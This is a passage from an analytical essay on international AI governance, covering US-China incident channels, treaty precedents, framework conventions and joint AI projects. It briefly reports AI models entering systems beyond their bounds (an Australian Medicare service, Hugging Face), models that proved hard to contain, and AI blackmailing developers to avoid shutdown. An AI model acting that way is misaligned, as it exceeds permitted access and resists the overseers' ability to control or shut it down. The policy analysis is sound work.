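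Both understandings come from television interviews with senior American officials, not from an agreed text. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account says Xi called for coordination on AI risks and for human control, and Trump called for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism. China thus publicly supports the general aim, but it is less clear whether it considers itself committed to anything.

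Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position in September. He welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This policy rules out a treaty with an international inspectorate but allows a channel between two governments, because a channel creates no institution above them.

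Competition over chips continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

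Chip restrictions need not prevent the United States and China from warning each other about accidents, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline during their arms race. The restrictions are a greater obstacle to reciprocal limits. China may see a cap on computing power as another way to keep it behind, and the United States would have to decide whether to relax the restrictions in return.

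### What counts as an incident and who answers

The governments have left the most practical questions open. After the September summit, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found nothing public on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident in the other for an attack.

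An accident in June 2026 shows how that could happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that individual records were accessed. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have found an American company's software inside a government system and might reasonably have suspected espionage.

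The nuclear powers also had to define which incidents required a warning. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war. An AI agreement needs a wider definition, because AI accidents are more varied and harder to detect. It could require an alert whenever a developer loses control of a model, someone steals the parameters of a dangerous one, or a model enters the other country's power, health or military networks without permission. It should also cover suspected cases, because officials might otherwise spend days confirming an incident before reporting it.

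Once a channel exists, silence becomes more alarming. Suppose that China finds an American model in the network of a power company and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is an attack. Suppose also that the United States would report 90 percent of real accidents promptly, and that if it were attacking it would falsely claim an accident 30 percent of the time. China can then revise its estimate as follows:

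- If an alert arrives, the chance of an attack is (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 8 percent.
- If no alert arrives, it is (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 64 percent.

Without a channel, China would have learned nothing from the same silence, and its estimate would have stayed at 20 percent. A channel that nobody answers at night could therefore be more dangerous than having no channel.

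In the same example, if an attacker would always claim an accident, the chance of an attack after an alert is about 22 percent, so the alert reassures no one. An alert should therefore include something the other side can check, such as the addresses the model is operating from or instructions for shutting it out.

Past experience suggests that a warning call may go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Washington-Moscow hotline had permanent staff who tested it every hour. A draft AI agreement should name the office responsible in each country, require regular tests and set a deadline for a first reply. It should also require developers to inform their own government of accidents quickly, because a government cannot report an accident it does not know about.

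Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has said that the two countries might start by exchanging technical information that reveals no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. Officials who knew each other from such exchanges would probably find it easier to judge a sudden warning.

### Humans in military decisions

Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent described would go much further, but how far depends on which of his phrases the governments adopt. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an offensive.

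"Involved" is just as vague. An officer who studies the evidence before approving an attack is involved, but so is one who approves a hundred targets an hour because a computer recommends them. To protect civilians, a clause would have to specify what the officer must know and how much time the officer gets to decide. Even then, a rival could not easily verify compliance. A weapon that waits for human approval may look the same as one that does not, and a software change can turn one into the other. This problem led Vaynman and Volpe to place military AI in their dead zone.

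Larger groups of states have made slow progress on the same question. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. It calls for human responsibility and for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it is not legally binding, and China did not endorse it.

On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Experts have two years to write a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), the decision followed 13 years of discussion and left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding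 agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The Geneva talks are fairer than a bargain between two presidents, because states that might be targets of such weapons can take part in writing the rules. They are also slower, and the conference decides by consensus. Washington and Beijing could help by putting their own understanding in writing and proposing it in Geneva. A binding rule seems unlikely to succeed if the two leading AI powers would not accept it between themselves.

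### Would China cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, July 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that all such agreements would harm the United States. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party makes sure Chinese companies do not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also argue that China wants limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up.

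A training limit without inspections would probably constrain the United States more than China, because their legal systems differ. An American company that broke the limit could face lawsuits, a hostile press and employees willing to testify, while a Chinese company with its government's support would have less to fear from any of these.

This is a good reason to insist on inspections, but a weaker reason to reject limits. Verification exists because rivals do not trust each other. The START inspectors checked the missiles rather than assuming that their hosts obeyed the law. The United States could also protect its companies by providing in its own law that the limits on them lapse if China refuses an inspection.

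Dodge and Hochberg reply that AI makes meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. This is a strong objection to any rule about how people use a model, but a weaker one to a limit on large training runs, which need data centres full of chips. Their own plan also relies on hardware that governments can track, since they want strict export controls on chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

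People evade those controls, just as they can evade a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations that sought the chips through cloud services. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in chip supply will last five to ten years. If so, the United States has more to offer China in exchange for a limit now than it will later. Waiting would make sense only if the United States expected to gain a decisive and safe lead in the meantime.

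The case against a warning channel is much weaker. If China failed to report an accident, the United States would know no less than it does today, and no American company would have given up any work. The main dangers are false reassurance and alerts that reveal a weakness the other side could exploit. Officials can reduce both by treating each message as one piece of evidence and sharing only what the other side needs to protect itself.

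### Equal limits for unequal rivals

When the superpowers negotiated START, each had about 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. A ceiling of 6,000 required each to give up about 40 percent, so equal limits also meant similar cuts.

The United States has much more computing power than China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The table sets Colossus 2's capacity at 100 and shows what some apparently equal rules would do.

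| Rule | American site | Chinese site | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap both at 7 | 7 | 7 | The United States, which would shut down 93 percent of its site |
| Cap both at 100 | 100 | 100 | The United States, because China could grow about fourteenfold while it stood still |
| Cut both by half | 50 | 3.5 | China, which would stay just as far behind |
| Freeze both | 100 | 7 | China, for the same reason |

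Two data centres cannot represent two whole countries, but the difficulty would remain even if the national gap were smaller. The unit used to set the limit also matters. Epoch AI notes that China has abundant energy but that Huawei's best chips use it less efficiently. An equal cap on electricity would therefore allow China less computing than the United States, and an equal cap on the number of chips would favour whichever country had better ones. A cap in H100-equivalents would be fairer, but the parties would have to agree on a conversion rate for every new chip.

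Rivals have accepted unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Britain and the United States each keep five tons of large warships for every three tons of Japan's. Japan resented the ratio and announced in 1934 that it would leave. A ratio for AI could cause the same resentment, especially if it were based on the countries' relative positions in a single year.

A limit on the size of each training run avoids some of this, because it would not take chips from anyone. The two countries could follow the same rule while keeping unequal numbers of data centres. But the United States would still give up more, since it could otherwise train larger models sooner. It would agree only if it feared those models or wanted something else from China, such as access for inspectors.

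### Two governments deciding for everyone

A warning channel reduces openness very little. The arrangements of 2026 do not require any researcher to stop work or withhold a paper. Reciprocal limits might restrict large developers, depending on where the cap was set, but would not affect most universities. The possible gain in security is large, because a misunderstood accident between two nuclear powers could lead to a war that neither wanted.

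Both governments also keep their sovereignty, since each decides what to report and no outside body can overrule it. But accountability is weaker. Citizens cannot judge whether their government has kept a promise if they do not know its wording, and the US Senate does not vote on an understanding that two presidents reach in conversation. Most incident reports will have to stay secret for a time, but governments could publish the definition of an incident, the office responsible and the number of alerts each year without helping an attacker.

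Privacy depends on what the alerts contain. A misbehaving model's logs may include its users' questions and personal files, which neither government should receive merely because an accident happened. A draft agreement could limit alerts to technical details and forbid the receiving government from using them for policing.

Other states have no say in these arrangements, even though an accident could hurt them first. The OpenAI model entered an Australian system, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that OpenAI has called for governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats.

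A wider duty to warn has a nuclear precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a country where a nuclear accident happens to notify the countries it may affect, directly or through the IAEA, and to tell them when and where it happened. The United States and China could accept a similar duty for AI while keeping their own channel for military emergencies.

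## Choosing a framework convention or common standards

States adopted the nuclear accident convention within five months of Chernobyl, probably because it required little more than prompt warning of an accident. Stricter duties take longer to negotiate, so states can start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later treaties, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, contrast this with the traditional method, in which states write a separate treaty for each issue, with no continuing process for developing it. States can also agree on minimum standards and let each government put them into its own law.

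### How the ozone treaties worked

By the early 1980s, many scientists suspected that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments could not agree on limits, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained none. Its parties promised to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research, share data and meet regularly. They also gave themselves the power to adopt protocols.

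Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs with deadlines for meeting them. They tightened those limits twice in the next five years.

| Agreement | What richer countries had to do about the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No specific limit |
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut consumption by half from 1998 |
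| London, 1990 | End consumption by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End consumption by 1996 |

Several clauses in the protocol are worth copying or adapting:

- The protocol could enter into force only after eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption. A group of small consumers could not start it alone.
- If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on a listed chemical, provided that it included enough of the main consumers. The change then bound every party without a new ratification. Adding a chemical to the list required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it.
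- Parties had to stop trading the listed chemicals with states outside the protocol. A country that stayed out would gradually lose its suppliers and customers.
- Poorer countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. From 1990 a fund paid their additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined after governments had agreed to create it.

The Montreal Protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its limit by buying CFCs abroad. An AI protocol could count a country's computing power in a similar way, adding to its domestic total what its companies rent abroad and subtracting what foreigners rent from them.

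All UN member states have joined the Montreal Protocol and phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

### Why AI is a harder case

CFC producers could switch to selling other chemicals, as DuPont, the largest of them, did after it began to support international limits in 1986. The American government estimated that preventing skin cancers would justify the cost of cutting CFCs even if no other country followed. Restraint was therefore the better choice for the United States whatever others did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

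A company barred from training a more capable model would have no harmless substitute that customers value as much, and a government that expects a military advantage from AI would have to give up that prospect. For AI, the fund and the trade limits would therefore have to change the interests of the leading states, whereas for ozone they mainly had to persuade other states to join.

CFCs also keep the same chemical formula, so a list written in 1987 was still accurate years later. Unlike a model in a data centre, they can be detected by anyone who samples the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising even though governments reported almost no production, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

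Starting with a framework convention also delays the detailed rules. The Montreal Protocol took effect three years and nine months after the Vienna Convention was adopted. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, its efficiency would increase about sixtyfold in that time, and a training threshold set in the convention would be out of date before the protocol took effect. Thresholds should therefore go in a schedule that the parties can change by vote.

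A framework convention does not guarantee that an effective protocol will follow. States adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and a protocol with binding limits in 1997, which entered into force only in 2005. The United States never ratified the protocol, the protocol did not limit China's emissions, and world emissions kept rising. AI looks more like climate change than ozone depletion, because the leading states would give up a lot by restraining themselves. A frightening accident might change that, but drafters cannot count on one.

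### The proposed convention on global AI challenges

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes that states quickly adopt a convention together with protocols on the most urgent issues. It lists three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about humanity's future with it. The paper argues that the UN process and the AI summits were not on track to handle the hardest cases, such as having to detect or prevent the development of unacceptably dangerous systems.

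Negotiating the protocols alongside the convention would avoid a gap like the two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. But it would also move the hardest bargaining earlier, and a dispute over one protocol could delay the rest. Drafters could instead attach one easy protocol at the start, such as a duty to report serious incidents, and set a date for a vote on the next. The convention could require developers to accept provisional safety tests if the parties missed that date, so that governments that want no rules would no longer benefit from delay.

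*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* argues against such a broad convention. It recommends targeted regimes for separate problems, beginning with armed conflict, because a narrower subject may leave less to disagree about. But the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had a narrow subject, and states still took 13 years to decide to start developing rules. Agreement seems to depend more on what the leading states would have to give up than on how many topics are negotiated.

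A broad agreement has the advantage of letting states trade one benefit for another. Suppose a safety rule would make a leading AI state better off by 5 units and a poorer state worse off by 2, while a fund for computing power would make the leading state worse off by 3 and the poorer one better off by 4. As separate treaties, both would fail because each would leave one state worse off. In one package, each state gains 2. The ozone fund worked in much the same way.

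### Certifying states instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed common standards for civilian AI, with a certificate for each state that meets them. Their plan has five steps:

1. An international body sets minimum standards for how a state must regulate AI.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to apply them to companies.
3. The body audits the state's laws and how well its regulator enforces them.
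4. If the state passes, the body certifies it.
5. Certified states refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell them inputs such as advanced chips.

Civil aviation already works partly like this. A UN agency audits how well each government oversees its airlines, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. Airlines answer to their own national regulator, so the international agency does not have to inspect every aircraft.

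Like O'Keefe's club, this approach respects sovereignty more than MIRI's draft does, and it keeps the international body small. Its weakness is that a certificate covers the regulator, not any particular model. An honest and competent regulator can still miss a dangerous system, particularly while safety tests remain unreliable.

Importers would also struggle to tell which products involve uncertified AI. They could easily identify a car with an uncertified driving system, but a car whose engineers used an uncertified model to design the brakes would look like any other. A workable protocol would probably have to start with AI services and products that run a model.

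States would join only if enough of their customers had already joined. Suppose a state earns 30 a year from AI exports and meeting the standards would cost it 10. If certified states buy a fifth of those exports, it would lose 6 by staying out, so it would not join. If they buy half, it would lose 15, so it would join. The founding members therefore need to be large markets.

Experience with European law suggests that a large market helps in spreading rules abroad but may not be enough. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the European Union's data protection law changed practice abroad because access to the European market depended on compliance. The Union's AI Act had not yet had the influence hoped for.

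The body would also face pressure to certify powerful states. Refusing a certificate to Paraguay would affect the body's members little, but refusing one to the United States or China could disrupt a large part of world trade. Publishing each audit, with reasons, would make undeserved certificates harder to defend.

Trager and colleagues leave military AI for later because they expect agreement on it to take longer. They hope that methods tested under civilian rules could later help to govern it. Until an agreement covers military AI, a government could move a sensitive project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate.

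### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) says the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and is open to countries outside Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Canada, Israel and Japan among the signatories.

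Parties must assess and address the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest decisions made using it. If a welfare office used AI to stop a disabled man's payments, he should be able to learn what role the system played and challenge the result.

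The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. The same hiring software could therefore be subject to binding duties in one country and much looser ones in another. During the negotiations, the United States reportedly pressed for more lenient duties on the private sector, which produces almost all frontier models.

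The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although these activities must still comply with international law. The convention's complaint procedures might therefore not cover an intelligence agency that used AI to search citizens' messages, even though few uses of AI threaten privacy more.

The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and no other ratification had been recorded by late October. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopaedia article, the convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so at least three member states must still ratify. The convention was not in force in early December 2026,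 and even with four more ratifications that month, it could not take effect before April 2027.

The Montreal Protocol took effect less than sixteen months after it was adopted. The Council of Europe's convention has already taken more than thirty months, even though it exempts defence and most unreleased systems and lets governments treat companies leniently. Its mild terms have evidently not been enough to make governments act quickly.

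### What the UN produced in 2026

The UN has built two of the institutions that a framework convention normally creates. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, assesses the evidence each year but may not prescribe policy. Governments meet to discuss AI policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to an opinion piece published by Singapore Law Watch, UN processes move slowly, but the Dialogue lets every country take part, which no group of powerful states or companies can offer.

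The panel released its preliminary report at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. At the meeting, António Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a network for training and cooperation, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency.

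None of these limits what a developer may build. The Global Fund is potentially the most important, because the ozone fund gave poorer states a reason to accept binding duties. But the ozone fund paid states to comply with a protocol, and the Global Fund has no protocol to support. If governments spend all the money before negotiating safety rules, they will have less to offer poorer states in return for accepting those rules.

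In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. In September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and on the same day Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that humans must keep control of AI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also records that the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A day later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

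When Guterres requested the framework in November, he wanted countries to develop it within a year and to include every part of the world, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Few treaties are completed that quickly, but a year might be enough for an incident-reporting protocol like the one adopted after Chernobyl, or for a convention that sets no limits, like the one signed in Vienna. Guterres is also about to leave office, so his successor would have to keep pressing countries to meet the deadline.

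### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed a letter urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning AI uses and systems that would be banned for everyone. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* reported that the letter asked for binding international rules instead of a pause or voluntary pledges, and that OpenAI, Meta and Google had consistently resisted outside oversight.

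With less than four weeks left before the letter's deadline, governments had reached no such agreement. The 22 countries' declaration was the closest in subject, but it did not include the United States and is probably not binding. The Geneva talks may still produce one red line, on autonomous weapons, but not in time. Guterres's new deadline is about eleven months after the letter's.

Calls for red lines continued in September 2026, when the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on them. Türk said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

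Türk's group of states is small enough to negotiate quickly and includes the ones that matter most. His examples are also easier to recognise than "superintelligence". But if a red line is defined by a model escaping, the developer will discover it only after the line has been crossed. The treaty would have to say what happens then, for example that the developer must stop using the model until an outside body has examined it. It should also protect researchers who test for dangerous behaviour deliberately, often by putting a model in a simulated office to see whether it will resort to blackmail. Punishing them for what they find would discourage such tests.

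### Legal routes that start now

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Lawyers can publish statements on how existing international law applies, which requires no new treaty. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and other lawyers did this for cyberattacks on hospitals and elections because they were frustrated by stalled talks, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. More than 100 leading experts signed each statement, and the UN has since quoted the group's work. The group also plans to address AI.

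This route is quick because the law already binds states. For example, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Lawyers could argue that a government breaches this duty if it learns that a company's model is breaking into foreign networks and does nothing. That argument would have been relevant to Australia when an OpenAI model entered its Medicare statistics service. But the duty depends on what the government knew, so it would do little about an accident that surprised everyone. A government may also reject the experts' reading of the law.

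States could seek more authority for such a reading from the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, and no state can veto the request. The climate opinion took more than two years and is not binding, but national courts and negotiators can rely on it.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. As in the stag hunt, this holds only if each country fears an unsafe victory and expects the other to hold back.

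*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) adds that states can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Including development is important because a treaty could then require a developer to report a large training run before it starts. The treaty could also require the developer to keep records of who uses the model and let an auditor examine those records before and after release.

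### The models that never reach the public

Many AI rules take effect when a company releases a model. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, these models had proved hard to contain or control, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A treaty that applied only at release might never cover the most dangerous systems.

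The Hugging Face hack shows that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Someone could also steal an unreleased model, or its developer could use it to build a stronger one. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it for its own research until October and then submits it for release. The examiners would see it nine months late, and by then the company might have used it to help design its successor.

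Release rules can even make this worse, because a stricter release test makes it more attractive to work with the model in private. If approval takes four months, a company loses four months of sales but may keep using the model internally.

The Council of Europe's convention exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that this exception brings a hack like the one on Hugging Face under the convention. But someone would have to know that a test was risky before applying the exception, and usually only the developer knows.

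Two proposals would close part of the gap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines rules that apply when a model is released with risk assessments, advance approval and reports on how data centres use their chips. An international agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for American law, would require developers to tell the government confidentially how far they have automated their own research. If a serious threat remained, the government could ask a court to block a model's development or internal use as well as its sale.

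A state certification scheme could turn these ideas into a minimum standard. To be certified, a state would need a regulator with power over any model above a training threshold, sold or unsold. The first duty would begin before training, and the next when employees started using the model for anything except safety testing. The regulator could keep technical details secret and report to the international body only how many such models it had examined and what it had ordered. That would protect trade secrets, but other states would have to trust the regulator until they could check its work.

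### Broad membership and weak limits

A framework convention can protect individuals better than the other agreements if its text gives them rights they can use. A right to contest an automated decision helps a person who has lost a job or a benefit, whatever happens to frontier AI. Regular public meetings and national reports also let journalists and opposition parties compare a government's promises with its conduct, whereas the presidents' conversations in 2026 gave them very little information for doing so.

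Researchers would keep most of their freedom. A professor could teach any training method and a university could publish its models unless a later protocol restricted either activity. States would also keep most of their sovereignty, because they could join the convention and refuse a protocol, except where the parties had agreed to be bound by a vote. Poorer countries would gain a say and possibly money, so the convention would be fairer than an agreement that the United States and China write for everyone.

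A framework convention falls short on security. Suppose that five states would accept at most 0, 10, 30, 60 and 90 days of testing before a company may use a new model. If all five must agree, they will require no tests. If three can go ahead with a protocol, they can require 30 days, but the two most permissive states will remain outside, and the leading developers may well be in those states. Trade limits on non-parties could draw those states in, as they did for the ozone treaty, or could drive developers to the states that stay out.

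Negotiators would face the same choice in setting the condition for entry into force. If the protocol required parties with two thirds of the world's AI computing power, it could not start without the United States, which almost certainly has more than a third and whose president has rejected global regulation. A lower threshold would let Europe, Japan, Canada and others begin, and they could build a working system of tests and audits for the United States to join later. Until it joined, the system would cover very few of the companies that train frontier models, though it would cover a large share of the people who use them.

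## Choosing a joint international AI project

In a joint project, several states would build the most advanced AI together, and most versions would restrict AI development by everyone else. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. A framework convention, by contrast, leaves companies to build AI and regulates them.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his government's plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It would have created an International Atomic Development Authority with very wide powers. According to the speech, which survives as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would:

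- control the world's supplies of uranium and thorium
- manage every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material, and own what the plant produced
- have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that it knew enough to recognise cheating
- license and inspect the less dangerous work that states and companies could still do.

Baruch argued that letting only the authority run dangerous plants would make inspection easier. If inspectors found anyone else running one, that would be a violation, whatever the owner said the plant was for.

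The plan drew on a report that a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the report proposed spreading reactors across several countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. It also proposed giving states "denatured" nuclear fuel, which the group wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. An AI project could make a similar mistake if it relied on safeguards built into the models it released, since users can remove those safeguards.

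The Soviet Union objected to both the penalties and the timetable. Baruch wanted no state to have a veto over punishment, so other states could have outvoted the Soviets. He also wanted an early survey of Soviet uranium, while the Americans kept their bombs until the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away halfway through after giving up very little. The Soviet counterproposal, five days later, put disarmament first. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would set penalties in its own law. The United States found this equally unacceptable.

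Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, who was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. By mid-1946 the Americans were also negotiating mainly for propaganda, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. On 31 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (the Department of Energy's *International Control*), but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption.

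The most useful lesson for AI is probably that each stage of the timetable should require comparable concessions from both sides. If a project required China to declare all its chips first, while American companies kept their best models until the last stage, China would have good reason to refuse.

### A shared laboratory that leaves rivals alone

European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to help rebuild European science after the war, as Chatham House recounts. Under a binding treaty, they pool money for machines none could afford alone. The treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Other countries remain free to build their own accelerators.

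People use "CERN for AI" to mean quite different projects. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, asks whether such a project should train frontier models, develop socially useful applications or do basic safety research, and whether it should be one site, a network or a fund. A drafter has to decide this early, because a safety laboratory could publish most of its work, while a frontier laboratory might have to keep its best models secret.

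European countries have agreed to set up a shared laboratory for frontier models, the European Future AI Lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will be a public-private venture with over €1 billion in initial funding, and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. A billion dollars would buy about 32,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. Those chips would take about fifteen months to repeat the largest training runs of 2025. Newer chips would give better value, but the laboratory will need much more money to catch up with the leading developers.

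A joint AI project could be worth having. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China individually but can preserve some technological choice by acting together. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens's case for a single European centre with long-term public funding.

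None of this would slow an AI race, and a well-funded laboratory might add another competitor. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the feasible versions add little safety, while those that would help, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are unrealistic. It argues instead for a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspectorate. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports a CERN for AI but thinks its biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states. The critics seem right about the race, but a public laboratory could give independent researchers enough computing power to check what companies say about their models, which few universities can do now.

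### One project and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its eventual aim would be to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Member states would require cloud companies to block all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would restrict chip exports to states that stayed outside or broke the rules. MIRI later chose the same limit for its proposed halt. Some drafters would make a joint project a condition for lifting a halt.

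MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them so that researchers could understand and limit them. It would build a more capable model only after proving the current one safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be tools for particular scientific problems, such as curing cancer, and members would share the results.

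Like the audits in the conditional AI safety treaty, this requirement could turn into a halt, and MAGIC might not move past its first models for many years. If governments became impatient and accepted weaker evidence, the world's only advanced AI project would go ahead without the caution that justified it.

Miotti (2026), one of MAGIC's designers, now emphasises prohibition, urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act without waiting for another warning shot. A treaty could combine MAGIC with prohibition by giving one laboratory the sole right to train large models while forbidding it to build superintelligence.

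### A shareholding body on the model of Intelsat

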